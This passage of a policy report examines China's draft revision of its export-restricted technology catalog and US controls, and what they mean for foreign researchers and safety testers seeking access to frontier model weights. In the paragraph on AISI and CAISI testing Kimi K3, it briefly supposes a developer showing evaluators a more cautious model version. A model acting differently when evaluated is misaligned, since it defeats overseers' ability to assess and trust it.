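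**Registration** is already compulsory, even though the list is only a draft. Since October 16, exporters have had to register before they export any listed technology, and the duty lasts until the revised catalog takes effect. It applies in four situations:

1. The exporter transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
2. The exporter licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign party.
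4. The ministry requires registration in some other case, by notice or similar means.

The last of these resembles an is-informed letter, though it requires only registration, not a license. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They must then report who will receive it, in which country, for what use and at what expected price.

### Open release and research under the draft

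Under the draft, publishing the weights of a model above the thresholds would count as an export. A ministry spokesperson said in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that open-source releases would get automatic licensing and similar measures, so a developer could export almost as soon as it filed. The controls would not cover technology that is already public. Kimi K3, for example, exceeds the limit of 2 trillion parameters, but Moonshot had published its weights months before the announcement.

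Early practice fits that account. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by October 22, six days after the announcement. Its source is Yuyuan Tantian, which has an interest in making the system look painless. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared 19 days after the announcement, so the new duty has not stopped leading developers from publishing weights.

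The automatic license probably doesn't extend to banned technology. A lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft told Yuyuan Tantian that companies cannot export banned technology at all but can apply for permission to export restricted technology. A developer might therefore be unable to publish a model trained on core data.

The draft has no general exemption for research. It excludes technology that has already become public through papers or open-source release, whereas the American fundamental research exclusion also covers results that researchers still intend to publish. A professor in Shanghai who has developed a new way to find software flaws with AI might need a license to email the method to a coauthor in London before the paper comes out. Automatic licensing would also apply to joint research that uses overseas resources. It is unclear whether a British institute testing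 a Chinese company's model would be treated as a partner in joint research or just as a foreign recipient.

China's position on remote access is clearer than the American one. The spokesperson said that the main test is whether restricted technology leaves China, and that offering a restricted model through an API does not count as such a transfer. By that test, a French student who inspects weights in Beijing might not receive an export either, while the same act in Boston could be a deemed export.

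| What a tester in London receives | US rules, if the model needs a license | Chinese draft, for a restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers through an API | Probably no export of the model, but unsettled | No export |
| A private copy of the weights | Export that needs a license | Export that needs a license |
| Weights that the developer has published | Not subject to the EAR | Automatic license for the release, no control afterward |
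| Weights for a joint research project | Export that needs a license | Export, with an automatic license if the project qualifies |

### If both countries restrict their strongest models

Suppose Commerce sends letters like its June 12 letter for all the strongest American models, and China adopts its draft but stops granting automatic licenses for open release. A researcher in São Paulo could not use the American models at all. She could still query the Chinese ones through an API, but to study a model's internal activity she would have to use weights that were already public.

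Those weights would become less useful with time. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in the 29 days after its release because nobody published better weights. If that continued until September 1, 2027, she would be studying abilities that closed models had reached a year earlier. The same could happen without any change in Chinese law if the leading developers kept their next models closed.

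Testers inside the two countries would have better access, but mostly to their own country's models. American testers could examine closed American models if the developers agreed, and Chinese testers could do the same with Chinese models, but neither group could easily check the other's findings. AISI and CAISI didn't have to rely on Moonshot for access when they assessed Kimi K3 together in July, because the weights were public. To assess a closed successor, they would have to use Moonshot's API, and Moonshot could recognize their accounts and show them a more cautious version of the model.

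American open-weight models could partly substitute for models restricted by export controls. Mozilla reports that Washington considered banning open weights over the summer but decided against it. The Commerce Department might still try to stop a particular release, but it would have to act before the weights were published. If Amazon kept releasing open-weight models about six months behind the best public ones, as it does now, researchers abroad could continue to inspect and retrain them.
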